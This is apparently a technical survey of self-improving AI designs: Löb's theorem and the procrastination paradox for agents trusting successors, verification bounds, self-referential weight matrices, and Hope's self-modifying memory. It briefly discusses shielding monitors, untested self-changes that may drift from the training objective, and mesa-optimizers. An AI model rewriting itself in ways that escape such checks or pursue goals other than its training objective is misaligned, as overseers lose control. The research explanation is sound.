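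Suppose such an agent considers replacing itself with a faster one of the same design, which uses the same formal system *T*. Write *G*(*b*) for "action *b* is at least as good as the default" and □*G*(*b*) for "*T* proves *G*(*b*)". The obvious argument for the replacement has four steps:

1. According to its code, the successor takes an action *b* other than the default only after checking a proof of *G*(*b*).
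2. So if the successor takes such an action *b*, then □*G*(*b*).
3. Whatever *T* proves about actions is true: □*G*(*b*) → *G*(*b*).
4. So every action the successor takes is at least as good as the default.

The agent can prove steps 1 and 2 by analysing the code, but step 3 causes trouble. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it must prove step 3 in *T* itself for every *b*.

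By Löb's theorem, a theory *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. Formally, for any statement φ, if *T* proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ is provable in *T*", then *T* proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that *T* does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. It also proves that if *T* does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. So "φ is false" contradicts *T*, which means *T* proves φ.

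Completing step 3 for every action would require *T* to prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including actions that would wreck the shop. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the default the worst possible policy. A sensible *T* proves no such thing, so the agent cannot approve its successor by this argument. The successor may still be safe, and an outside mathematician who trusts *T* may be able to see this. The agent could still approve the successor by working out each of the successor's actions in advance and proving each one good, but then it would have to do the successor's reasoning itself.

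Adding step 3 to *T* as an axiom makes *T* inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what can go wrong with an agent whose goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent without the extra axiom cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The inability to trust future proofs therefore prevents this failure, and any remedy for that inability must also prevent it.

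### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, gives each successor a weaker system. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the assumption that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent is using *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite this way. Starting from *T*₁₀₀₀ would allow more rewrites, but still a finite number.

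Fallenstein found a different sequence of systems, in which each *T*ₙ trusts *T*ₙ₊₁. The index increases at each step, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. The trust covers only statements that something holds for every number ℓ, where a computer can check each ℓ separately. If the environment is computable, one such statement is that, for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ.

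A comparison of total rewards over an endless future isn't directly of this form. Fallenstein and Soares convert it by keeping each reward between 0 and 1 and multiplying the reward at time *t* by a weight γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. The agent must then prove, for every pair of cut-off times *m* and *n*:

(weighted reward from the new action up to *m*) + (all weights after *m*) ≥ (weighted reward from the default up to *n*)

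The left side includes the greatest possible reward after *m*. This allowance shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, so requiring the inequality for every *m* and *n* amounts to comparing the full totals. If the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are all computable fractions, a computer can check the inequality for any single pair of *m* and *n*. The method makes long chains of successors possible in Fallenstein and Soares's model, but they had difficulty extending it to Gödel machines and left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

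An agent could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he did not show that they would preserve their properties in their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results on this preservation for agents that maximise expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it made its observations. However, avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system, designed by Christiano and others to get around the obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

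### Is the Gödel machine caught?

A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same system. It cannot prove its own consistency either, so it cannot rule out that it is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine could prove anything, and so might by luck adopt the best possible policy without being rewritten. Fallenstein and Soares therefore argue that the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is.

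Fallenstein and Soares doubt that the machine can prove a target theorem. Their doubt is compatible with Schmidhuber's argument that the proof behind the first self-change already covers later ones, because he describes what follows once the machine has proved such a theorem.

Whether a machine can prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on depends on the rewrite. In the earlier example of a machine that deleted its proof searcher, the axioms limited how fast any program could earn and how soon the machine could switch again. Under those limits, waiting was worse even if the old searcher later accepted rewrites at random, and the new software had no searcher whose reliability had to be proved. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof in that case, so the claim that no rewrite is provably better than carrying on is too strong. Nor does it prevent one for the earlier rewrite that raised earnings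 without changing what the searcher finds or when, because any harmful rewrite would then arrive whether or not the machine had switched.

A faster proof searcher is harder to justify. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The benefit may well be easy to prove if the time saved goes to the solver. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and to prove that in general, the machine would have to trust its own future proofs. The obstacle is therefore greatest for changes to the part of the machine that makes improvements, which Hutter's systems could not change at all.

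### Proofs about an imperfect computer

Missing proofs make a machine reject good changes. False axioms are more dangerous, because they can make it accept bad ones.

Suppose an axiom states that a memory cell keeps its value until an instruction changes it, and a stray particle flips a cell from 0 to 1. The axioms still imply that the cell contains 0. The instruction that turns memory contents into theorems then reads the cell and adds the theorem that the cell contains 1. The proof now includes a contradiction, from which the machine could derive a target theorem for a ruinous rewrite. The false axiom has made the machine's reasoning inconsistent, so the optimality theorem no longer applies.

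The probabilistic version of the machine avoids this failure because, as Schmidhuber notes, a prediction with a probability below 1 need not produce a contradiction when it turns out wrong. Fallenstein and Soares allow for a similar breakdown in their model. They add a term for the case in which the agent's next step is something other than making an observation and taking the chosen action. The term is the probability of that case multiplied by its utility.

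Someone still has to supply the probabilities used in the proof. Consider a rewrite that gains 1 unit if the hardware works and loses 1,000 if it fails. If the supplied chance of failure is one in a million, the expected gain is about 0.999 units, and the machine can prove the rewrite worthwhile. But if the true chance is one in a hundred, the rewrite loses about 9 units on average, even though the proof is valid for the supplied probability.

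### What one can prove about a trained network

The hardware axioms can describe a trained network exactly, because its weights and arithmetic are all in the computer's memory. Stating a theorem about the network that would be worth proving is much harder. For a program that sorts jobs by length, success is easy to define as each job being no longer than the next. But suppose a repair shop uses a network to estimate repair times from photographs of cars. A useful theorem would be that its estimates will be close to the true times for the cars that come in. The axioms would then have to relate patterns of pixels to mechanical faults, and nobody knows how to write that relation down. If the network also keeps learning, its future weights depend on future photographs, so the theorem must cover every set of weights that those photographs could produce.

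Neural-network verification settles for narrower statements. It typically proves that for every input in a given range, the output stays within given bounds. A tiny network that scores jobs can illustrate the method. Its inputs are the hours *h* that a job needs, between 2 and 3, and the days *d* that it has waited, between 0 and 1. It computes:

u = max(0, h − d)

v = max(0, d − h + 2)

score = u + v

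Since *h* − *d* lies between 1 and 3, so does *u*. By the same arithmetic, *v* lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 1 and 4. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do.

The bounds are loose because *u* and *v* are never both at their highest or both at their lowest. When *h* − *d* is at least 2, *v* is 0 and the score equals *h* − *d*. When *h* − *d* is less than 2, the score is 2. The score therefore lies between 2 and 3. Finding this exact range required separate calculations for *v* equal to zero and *v* positive. A network with 50 such units can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about 10¹⁵, so verifiers for large networks often have to accept looser bounds.

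Self-modification loosens the bounds further. In the formula for the score, *u* and *v* each have a weight of 1. If the network can move each weight by up to 0.1 every night, then after 10 nights the weights lie between 0 and 2, and the simple method can only place the score between 0 and 8. After 100 nights the weights lie between −9 and 11 and the score between −36 and 44, a range that is still proven but too wide to be useful.

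A designer can get a lasting guarantee by putting fixed code around the network, such as a line that replaces any score above 5 with 5 and any score below 0 with 0. The bounds then hold whatever weights the network adopts, as long as it can't alter that line. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a more general form, called shielding, in which a simple monitor around the agent limits what it can do. But the shop's queue could still be badly ordered, since scores between 0 and 5 can put the jobs in any order.

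### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on a Gödel machine implementation in 2011 and 2012 but had not finished it when Steunebrink was interviewed in 2013. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) describes a later, smaller-scale project on the problem of trusting successors, based on an interview with Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Kumar's team tried to implement toy agents in a setting called Botworld, using model polymorphism, which requires a proof that an action is safe for some unspecified number of further steps.

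The team worked in a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks them. They aimed to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection, which Kumar called a massive undertaking. According to Creighton, existing software offered too little support for such reasoning. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype agent would require, but Kumar did not report a working prototype.

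A language model could now serve as the suggester, with a theorem prover as the verifier. The verifier would check every proof, so the model would not need to be trustworthy, and a good model might find proofs far sooner than a search that starts with the shortest programs. But the model could not help when no proof exists, or correct a false axiom.

Zhang and colleagues connect language models with the Gödel machine more directly through their introspective program, which simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and then modifies itself. The program is equivalent to a Gödel machine almost by definition, because the equivalence depends on installing the Gödel machine's own proof test and proof searcher. The result is a valid way to express the design, but it provides no new way of finding a proof.

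Limiting the simulation doesn't remove the logical obstacles either. Zhang and colleagues say they avoid Rice's theorem by judging only behaviour within the simulated steps, and Löb's theorem by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over the same period. That may work for the original program, which they concede gives up global optimality. But the version equivalent to a Gödel machine has to prove target theorems about the rest of its life, and the limit on simulation only divides its search into stages. It therefore has the same difficulty proving that its rewrites are worthwhile.

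Zhang and colleagues also do not claim that today's language models implement either version. Both versions require a program that can recover its own complete source code, and the researchers point out that a language model cannot access all its weights while it runs.

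## The self-referential weight matrix: a network that rewrites its own weights

Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes a recurrent network (one whose activity at each step feeds into the next) that, unlike a language model, can read all its weights while it runs. It can also change them. Each weight has a binary address. Some of the network's outputs give the address of a weight to read, whose value becomes an input at the next step. Other outputs give the address of a weight to change and the size of the change. The weights that produce these addresses have addresses too, so the network can also change how it modifies itself.

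Two equations describe reading and writing:

val(*t* + 1) = Σ g(‖ana(*t*) − adr(*w*)‖²) × *w*(*t*)

*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) + Δ(*t*) × g(‖adr(*w*) − mod(*t*)‖²)

Here adr(*w*) is the address of weight *w*, and ana and mod are the addresses the network outputs for reading and writing. The sum runs over all weights, val is the value the network receives, and Δ is the size of the change. The function g is 1 when two addresses match and falls to almost 0 as they move apart. A table lookup would find the same weight, but g varies smoothly, so gradient descent can work out how a slightly different address would have affected the error. Gradient descent adjusts only the network's initial weights, and the network makes all later changes itself.

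Finding the exact gradient takes a lot of memory and computation because the training algorithm must record how each current weight depends on each starting weight, and update that record at every step. A network with 1,000 connections needs a million such numbers, and one with the 968,000 weights of the later video-game network would need nearly a trillion. Schmidhuber also expected training to get stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

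Schmidhuber (1993), in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*, called the design a thought experiment, left experiments for future work, and mentioned a variant that needed less computation and had fewer local minima. Almost thirty years later, Irie and colleagues found few if any practical studies of such networks. Their version drops the addresses and changes many weights at once, an approach that also goes back to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s.

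### Fast weights and the delta rule

That approach originally used two networks. A slow network, whose weights change only in training, computes changes to the weights of a fast network while both are running. Irie and colleagues started from DeltaNet, a 2021 design of this kind. At each step *t*, it receives an input *x*ₜ and computes:

*k*ₜ, *v*ₜ, *q*ₜ, βₜ = *W*_slow *x*ₜ

*v̄*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*k*ₜ)

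*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v̄*ₜ) ⊗ φ(*k*ₜ)

*y*ₜ = *W*ₜ φ(*q*ₜ)

The fast matrix *W* works like a lookup table. The key *k* determines where to write, the value *v* is what to write, and the query *q* determines where to read the output *y*. The function φ, usually softmax, turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The function σ turns β into a learning rate between 0 and 1.

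The third equation is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960. It looks up the value *v̄* stored at the key and moves it part of the way towards the new value *v*. Suppose a repair shop's table estimates brake jobs at 4 hours and the new value is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the delta rule changes the estimate to 5. A purely additive rule with a learning rate of 1 would store 10, because it adds the new value without removing the old one.

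The sign ⊗ stands for the outer product, which combines two lists into a table. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of the first list times the *j*th number of the second. For example, (2, 3) ⊗ (0, 1) is a table whose first column is (0, 0) and whose second is (2, 3). The list (0, 1) is one-hot, meaning it has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A one-hot key therefore puts the whole correction into one column, but most keys are not one-hot and spread it over several.

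DeltaNet's slow weights stay fixed after training, so the same input to this layer always produces the same key and learning rate. Irie and some of his co-authors had built a third network that changed the slow weights, but its own weights were fixed. A fourth network could change those, but then its weights would be fixed too.

### One matrix in place of two

The self-referential weight matrix removes these levels by computing its own changes:

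*y*ₜ, *k*ₜ, *q*ₜ, βₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*x*ₜ)

*v̄*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*k*ₜ)

*v*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ φ(*q*ₜ)

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(*v*ₜ − *v̄*ₜ) ⊗ φ(*k*ₜ)

From each input, the matrix produces an output, a key, a query and a learning rate. The key and the query are each used to look up a value in the same matrix. The update then moves the value at the key towards the value at the query. The last equation is the delta rule, applied here to the matrix that produced the key, the query and the learning rate.

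If the input has *d*_in numbers and the output has *d*_out, the matrix has *d*_in columns and *d*_out + 2*d*_in + 1 rows. The rows produce the output, the key, the query and β, so a change to a column can affect all four. In practice, Irie and colleagues used four learning rates, one for each group of rows. They also divided each layer into several smaller matrices, called heads, that each handled part of the input.

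A small example shows the matrix changing its own update rule. If the input has two numbers and the output has one, the matrix has six rows and two columns. The same input arrives twice, and φ(*x*) is (1, 0), so the output, key, query and β come from column 1 both times.

| Row | Column 1 at the start | Column 2 at the start | Column 1 after step 1 | Column 2 after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
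| Key, first number | 10 | −30 | −10 | −15 |
| Key, second number | −10 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Query, first number | −10 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Query, second number | 10 | −30 | −10 | −15 |
| β | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.375 |

At step 1, the output is 2 and the key is (10, −10). Softmax turns this key into (1, 0) to eight decimal places, so the key selects column 1. The query (−10, 10) selects column 2 in the same way. Since σ(0) is 0.5, column 1 moves halfway towards column 2, and its output entry goes from 2 to 4. Column 2 doesn't change.

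Step 2 uses the altered column 1. The output is now 4, the key selects column 2, the query selects column 1, and the learning rate is σ(1.1), or about 0.75. Column 2 therefore moves about three quarters of the way towards column 1. In DeltaNet, the second step would have used the same key and learning rate as the first.

The equations never compare the result with a correct answer. If the right output for this input was 2, the matrix gave the right output before the first change and a wrong one after it. A network can still learn from its mistakes when its inputs include the correct answers, but only if training has produced a starting matrix that uses them well.

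Every number in the matrix can change, but with a single learning rate they can't all change independently. Both *v* and *v̄* are mixtures of existing columns, so each update only mixes the columns again. In both starting columns of the example, β equals 0.55 × (output entry − 2), and the same is true of every column the matrix can reach. The four separate learning rates relax this constraint because they let the output entry and β move by different fractions.

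### Training time and run time

Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, *W*₀. For each training sequence, the network starts with *W*₀ and changes its own weights as it reads the inputs. The training procedure then works backwards through those changes to find how to adjust *W*₀ to lower the loss. In the video-game experiments, it went back 50 steps.

The training loss thus measures the combined effect of the self-changes. Training may not correct a harmful change at one step if a later change repairs the damage before it affects an output that counts toward the loss. After training, *W*₀ stays fixed. The network starts each new sequence with a copy of *W*₀, then modifies that copy without testing the changes.

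The layers around the matrix stay fixed, as do its size and equations. These layers include the 15-layer image-processing network that supplied the matrix's inputs in the games. Irie and colleagues could in principle have made the surrounding layers self-referential too, but the image-processing layers would have needed a special implementation.

It is hard to tell what changes a trained matrix has learned to make to itself. In the games, all four learning rates, σ(β), stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, so the network never came close to using them to turn off its updates. It could still have kept an update small by producing a query similar to the key, because *v* − *v̄* is then close to zero. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* describes a later network of this type whose learned procedure was very hard for its designers to interpret. Showing all the changes in that network would require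 plotting 128 matrices over time.

### Experiments with images and games

Irie and colleagues first tested the matrix on few-shot image classification. The network saw one or five labelled images from each of five classes and then had to classify a new image, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. The classes came from Omniglot, which has handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, or from Mini-ImageNet, which has colour photographs in 100 classes. The test classes did not appear in training, and each test assigned the labels at random, so the network had to learn the classes from the examples.

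With one example per class, the self-referential network classified 97.4% of Omniglot images and 47.0% of Mini-ImageNet images correctly, compared with 97.2% and 47.0% for DeltaNet. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, it scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. HyperTransformer, a method designed for few-shot learning, scored 53.8% on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 67.1% with five. The single self-referential matrix did about as well as DeltaNet's separate slow and fast networks, with fewer trained weights on Mini-ImageNet (3.6 million against 5.5 million), but self-reference brought no clear gain in accuracy. Training was also unreliable, since with many settings some runs never did better than guessing.

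A second test changed the task partway through. The network classified a stream of Omniglot images, receiving each correct label one step late, and after 74 steps the images switched to Mini-ImageNet without warning. Before the switch, DeltaNet scored 92.2% and the self-referential network 92.3%. Afterwards, DeltaNet averaged 50.4% and the self-referential network 53.3%. The self-referential network's accuracy rose from 20.9% on the first image of each new class to 46.0% on the second and 58.0% on the tenth. When Mini-ImageNet came first, its lead after the switch was smaller, at 92.9% against 92.2%. These results are what we would expect if the network adapts its way of learning to each task, though its advantage over DeltaNet, whose slow weights are fixed, was modest.

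For reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from reward, they used ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. They trained each network on six games together for 300 million steps, using 200 levels per game, and tested it on levels it had not seen. They trained every network three times. One comparison network was the self-referential matrix with its self-modification removed. Another was an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with fixed weights and a memory. The table gives the average normalised scores, multiplied by 100, with standard deviations in brackets:

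| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network (no memory) | 22.5 (2.6) | 16.4 (1.6) |
| LSTM | 28.3 (1.4) | 15.7 (1.6) |
| Matrix without self-modification | 27.0 (1.8) | 15.3 (1.9) |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 (1.6) | 18.6 (1.7) |
| Self-referential matrix | 34.6 (1.8) | 20.0 (1.8) |

Changing weights at run time clearly helped. On new levels, the self-referential matrix scored 4.7 points more than the version without self-modification, which is over twice the standard deviation of either score. It beat DeltaNet by 1.4 points, less than one standard deviation. The evidence that a network benefits from changing its own update rule is therefore much weaker.

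The benefit also varied by game. On new levels of Bigfish, self-modification raised the raw score from 4.7 to 9.0, while on Leaper and Plunder it made almost no difference. The self-referential network processed 1,700 steps per second, about half the feedforward network's 3,500.

When Irie and colleagues trained and tested a version that returned to *W*₀ every 50 steps instead of once per episode, its scores fell to 28.5 on training levels and 16.1 on new ones, close to those of the matrix without self-modification. The useful changes evidently took more than 50 steps to build up. They also replaced DeltaNet's slow weights with a self-referential matrix and tested it on four games in which the player sees only part of the level. The score rose from 51.8 to 59.0 on training levels but only from 38.0 to 38.5 on new ones.

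### Selection without gradient descent

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, used a similar matrix but did not train *W*₀ with gradient descent. They started with random weights and let the network change itself over 1,000 steps of a task. They then added the changed version to a store and chose the next version to run, strongly favoring those with higher average reward. The store had 100 performance bands, each holding its 100 most recent versions.

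After changes take effect, this method adds an acceptance test based on measured performance. A version that performs badly seldom runs again, so its changes have little influence on later versions. The older success-story algorithm also tested changes afterwards, but it kept only one line of descent, while this method stores many competing lines.

The network learned to choose an option that always gave a reward of 1 over one that always gave 0 after about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Adding random noise to the weights and keeping the best result worked equally well. On Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than the one changed by noise, and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had also favoured better ways of self-modifying. That would explain the faster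 improvement, but they ran only five seeds and described their evaluation as minimal.

They also proved that self-reference does not increase the range of functions a network can compute. A large enough recurrent network with fixed weights can match the outputs of any self-referential network by storing the self-referential network's weights in its memory and updating them there. When gradient descent sets the starting values, the reasons to use a self-referential matrix are therefore practical, such as ease of training. Like a self-referential network, an ordinary recurrent network that learns through its memory updates that memory without checking whether the update helps.

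### Learning without forgetting

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber later trained self-referential networks to learn several tasks in sequence. Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* describes a training loss with three parts for two tasks, A and B. The first part measures the network's errors on A after it has seen examples of A. The other two measure its errors on B and on A after it has also seen examples of B.

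The last part was essential. Without it, networks that learned A and then B ended at about 20% accuracy on A, which is chance level for five classes. During training, the error on the earlier task rose just as the network became able to learn the later one. Gradient descent had found update rules that learned quickly by overwriting earlier learning, which the loss did not penalise without that last part.

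The networks trained with the full loss also retained earlier tasks on datasets not used in training. After learning handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and then photographs from CIFAR-10, one such network classified 81.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 43.7% for a network trained without the last part of the loss. Its accuracy on the digits had been 75.4% before it learned the photographs, so learning the second task improved its performance on the first.

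In a standard test called Split-MNIST, a network learns the ten digits two at a time and must then tell all ten apart. After further training on sequences of five tasks, the self-referential network reached 84.3% accuracy. The best competing method in the comparison, which also used meta-learning, reached 79.0%, and plain gradient descent reached 19.5%. None of these methods stored old examples to train on again.

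Methods built on large pretrained image models still scored much higher. On a simplified version of a test with 100 classes of photographs, the self-referential network scored 68.3%, even with a pretrained image model supplying its inputs. Two methods that adapt such models through learned prompts had scored 83.9% and 86.5% on the harder original test. Later work has applied learned self-modification to language models, as in the Hope architecture.

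### Unfamiliar inputs and longer sequences

Training can show that a starting matrix leads to low average loss on the training sequences. Tests on new sequences of the same kind and length can show that the low loss isn't just due to memorisation. Neither guarantees anything about a particular update or a different kind of input.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* reports that performance can depend heavily on the training data. A network trained on characters and photographs scored 72.2% on pairs of digits and 65.3% on pairs of CIFAR-10 photograph classes, where guessing gives 50%. After further training on characters alone, with the best version chosen by testing on digits, it scored 84.3% on the digits but only 55.8% on the photographs. Unfamiliar data is not always harder. Networks trained on Omniglot characters and Mini-ImageNet photographs did better on MNIST digits, which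 they had never seen, than on new Mini-ImageNet classes.

Longer sequences reduced accuracy even with familiar kinds of image. When a network trained with five examples per class received fifteen at test time, its accuracy on the ten-digit task fell from 74.6% to 65.5%, despite the extra evidence. In another test, a network averaged 92.3% on sequences of five character tasks, 82.0% on ten and 67.6% on twenty. Part of this second decline may come from having more to remember in the same number of weights, but that doesn't explain the first.

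Under the update equation, a matrix can work over short sequences and fail over long ones. One example is a matrix with two columns whose rows for the key, query and β hold the same number in both columns. Any mix of the two columns gives the same number in those rows, so the update leaves them unchanged. If they always give key shares of (0.6, 0.4), query shares of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.5, the difference between the two output weights grows by 4% at every step. After 20 steps it has slightly more than doubled, which a network might tolerate. After 200 steps it is about 2,550 times as large as it was at the start. Training on sequences of 20 steps would show little sign of this problem, and keeping the learning rate below 1 doesn't prevent it.

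A similar problem occurs in related networks. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied language models that compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size and update it with each new token. Many predicted text much worse beyond the length used in training. In one model, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the numbers in the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu concluded that such models fail when long inputs produce states that did not occur in training.

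Their remedy was to start some training sequences from the final state of another sequence instead of from zero. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on 2,000-token sequences could handle sequences of 128,000 tokens. Their analysis doesn't directly cover the self-referential matrix, since the models they studied compute each update with fixed weights. But the danger seems greater for the matrix because its state is also its update rule, so a state not covered in training can make the network learn in a way that was never evaluated.

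*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* proposes much the same remedy, carrying the changed weights from one training sequence into the next, but leaves it for future work. Covering more states in training still wouldn't ensure that a network can recover from a bad one. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. At extreme lengths, repeated updates degraded the information needed for later steps, and the learned procedure did not reliably repair it. An error can likewise persist in the self-referential matrix. Because that matrix, unlike a looped transformer, rewrites its own weights, the error can also affect the updates needed to correct it.

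Irie and colleagues acknowledge that self-modifications are not guaranteed to preserve the training objective in the long run. They cite work on mesa-optimizers, learned systems that search for ways to reach an objective that may differ from their training objective. Resetting the weights to *W*₀ after each episode stops harmful changes from accumulating, but it also erases whatever the network learned during the episode.

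## Hope and SEAL: learned self-updating in language models

A language model in ordinary use doesn't change its weights. It can respond to the text in front of it, but it keeps no record of that text once it is gone. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The paper introduces Hope, a language model that develops the idea behind the self-referential weight matrix and changes some of its own weights as it reads. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, which teaches an ordinary language model to write its own training material and then uses that material for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

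### Learning problems inside learning problems

Behrouz and colleagues argue that a network and its optimizer (the procedure, such as gradient descent, that turns errors into weight changes) are both associative memories. Each learns to map keys to values by solving an optimization problem. These problems are nested, and they differ in the data they receive and in how often they update.

Gradient descent with momentum has two such levels. Momentum keeps a running total of the slopes, *m*, and moves each weight by that total instead of by the latest slope alone:

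*m*ₜ₊₁ = *m*ₜ + η × (slope of the loss at *W*ₜ)

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *m*ₜ₊₁

Here η is the step size. In the repair shop, *w* starts at 0, its best value is 4 and the slope is *w* − 4. With a step size of 0.5, the total is −2 after the first evening, so *w* rises to 2. On the second evening the slope is −2, the total becomes −3 and *w* rises by 3 to 5. The new slope contributes 1 of that rise, and the remembered slope contributes 2. Practical versions usually shrink the old total at each step, which limits overshooting. The total is a memory of past slopes, and *w* is a slower memory of the shop's records.

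Linear attention, a form of fast-weight network, has a similar structure. Each input produces a key *k* and a value *v*, and the layer stores the pair in a matrix:

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ ⊗ *k*ₜ

This is one step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on the loss −⟨*Mk*, *v*⟩. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so the loss falls as *Mk*, the value that *M* returns for *k*, lines up with *v*. The layer therefore learns quickly from the current text, using keys and values produced by weights learned slowly during training. The delta rule is also gradient descent, but on the squared difference between the stored value and the new one.

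Behrouz and colleagues rank the parts of a system by update frequency, the number of updates a part makes per unit of time, where one unit is one update step over one data point. They find two extremes in the Transformer, the standard design for language models. The attention layers recompute how the preceding text bears on each new token (a word or part of a word), so their frequency is infinite. The MLP blocks, layers whose weights hold knowledge from training, have a frequency of 0 because they never change while the model is in use. Hope adds parts with frequencies in between.

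The mathematics is sound, but it shows less than it may seem to. Any change Δ to a matrix *W* solves an optimisation problem of this kind, because *W* + Δ is the matrix *W*′ that minimises

−⟨*W*′, Δ⟩ + ½‖*W*′ − *W*‖²

This holds even if Δ is random. Describing an update as the solution to an optimisation problem therefore doesn't show that the update is useful. Behrouz and colleagues similarly distinguish memory, which they define as any neural update that an input causes, from learning, the process of acquiring useful memory. Only experiments can show whether extra levels produce learning in this sense.

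### Hope's self-modifying memory

Hope combines two components. The first is a self-modifying version of Titans, an earlier design with a memory network that learns while it reads. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts this component to images, describes it as five coupled memories. One stores content, and the other four produce the keys, the values, the learning rate and the retention, meaning how much of the old content survives an update. For an input *x*ₜ:

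*k*ₜ = *M*_key(*x*ₜ)

*v*ₜ = *M*_value(*x*ₜ)

ηₜ = *M*_rate(*x*ₜ)

αₜ = *M*_retention(*x*ₜ)

In DeltaNet, weights that stay fixed after training compute these quantities (apart from retention, which it doesn't have). In Hope, the memories that compute them also change as the model reads.

*HOPE*, an independent reproduction of the design, identifies the update as a gated delta rule with targets that the model generates itself. If a memory is a single matrix, one can write such a rule as:

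*M*ₜ = αₜ *M*ₜ₋₁ − ηₜ (*M*ₜ₋₁ *k*ₜ − *v̂*ₜ) ⊗ *k*ₜ

Here *v̂*ₜ is the target for that memory. When α is 1, this is the ordinary delta rule, which moved the earlier estimate for brake jobs from 4 hours to 5. With α at 0.9, the old estimate would first shrink to 3.6, and the update would then raise it to 4.6.

The retention factor α makes it possible to clear out old content, but small errors in α have large effects. If α stays at 0.99, about 37% of an entry remains after 100 steps, provided nothing overwrites it. At 0.9, about 0.003% remains. Since one of Hope's memories produces α and can itself change, an unhelpful update to that memory could erase content in all the others, and no step in the update checks whether that content was correct.

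The design's separate memories can change their keys, learning rates and stored content in different ways, whereas a single update to the 2022 matrix altered the same column in all its rows. The memories can also be small multilayer networks, which can store more complicated mappings than a matrix can. But as with the 2022 matrix, a correct answer can influence an update only if it is already in the text.

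### Memory blocks at several speeds

Hope's second component, the continuum memory system, replaces the Transformer's fixed MLP block with several blocks that update at different intervals. A block ℓ with an interval of *C*ₗ steps leaves its weights θₗ alone until the interval ends, then applies all the accumulated slopes at once:

θₗ ← θₗ − (sum of η × slope of the loss over the last *C*ₗ steps)

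The model in *HOPE* reads raw bytes in chunks of 512, and its blocks update every 512, 1,024 and 2,048 bytes. Behrouz and colleagues intend the faster blocks to adapt quickly and retain knowledge briefly, and the slower ones to retain it longer. They argue that such a system can partly recover what a fast block forgets, since a slower block may still hold it.

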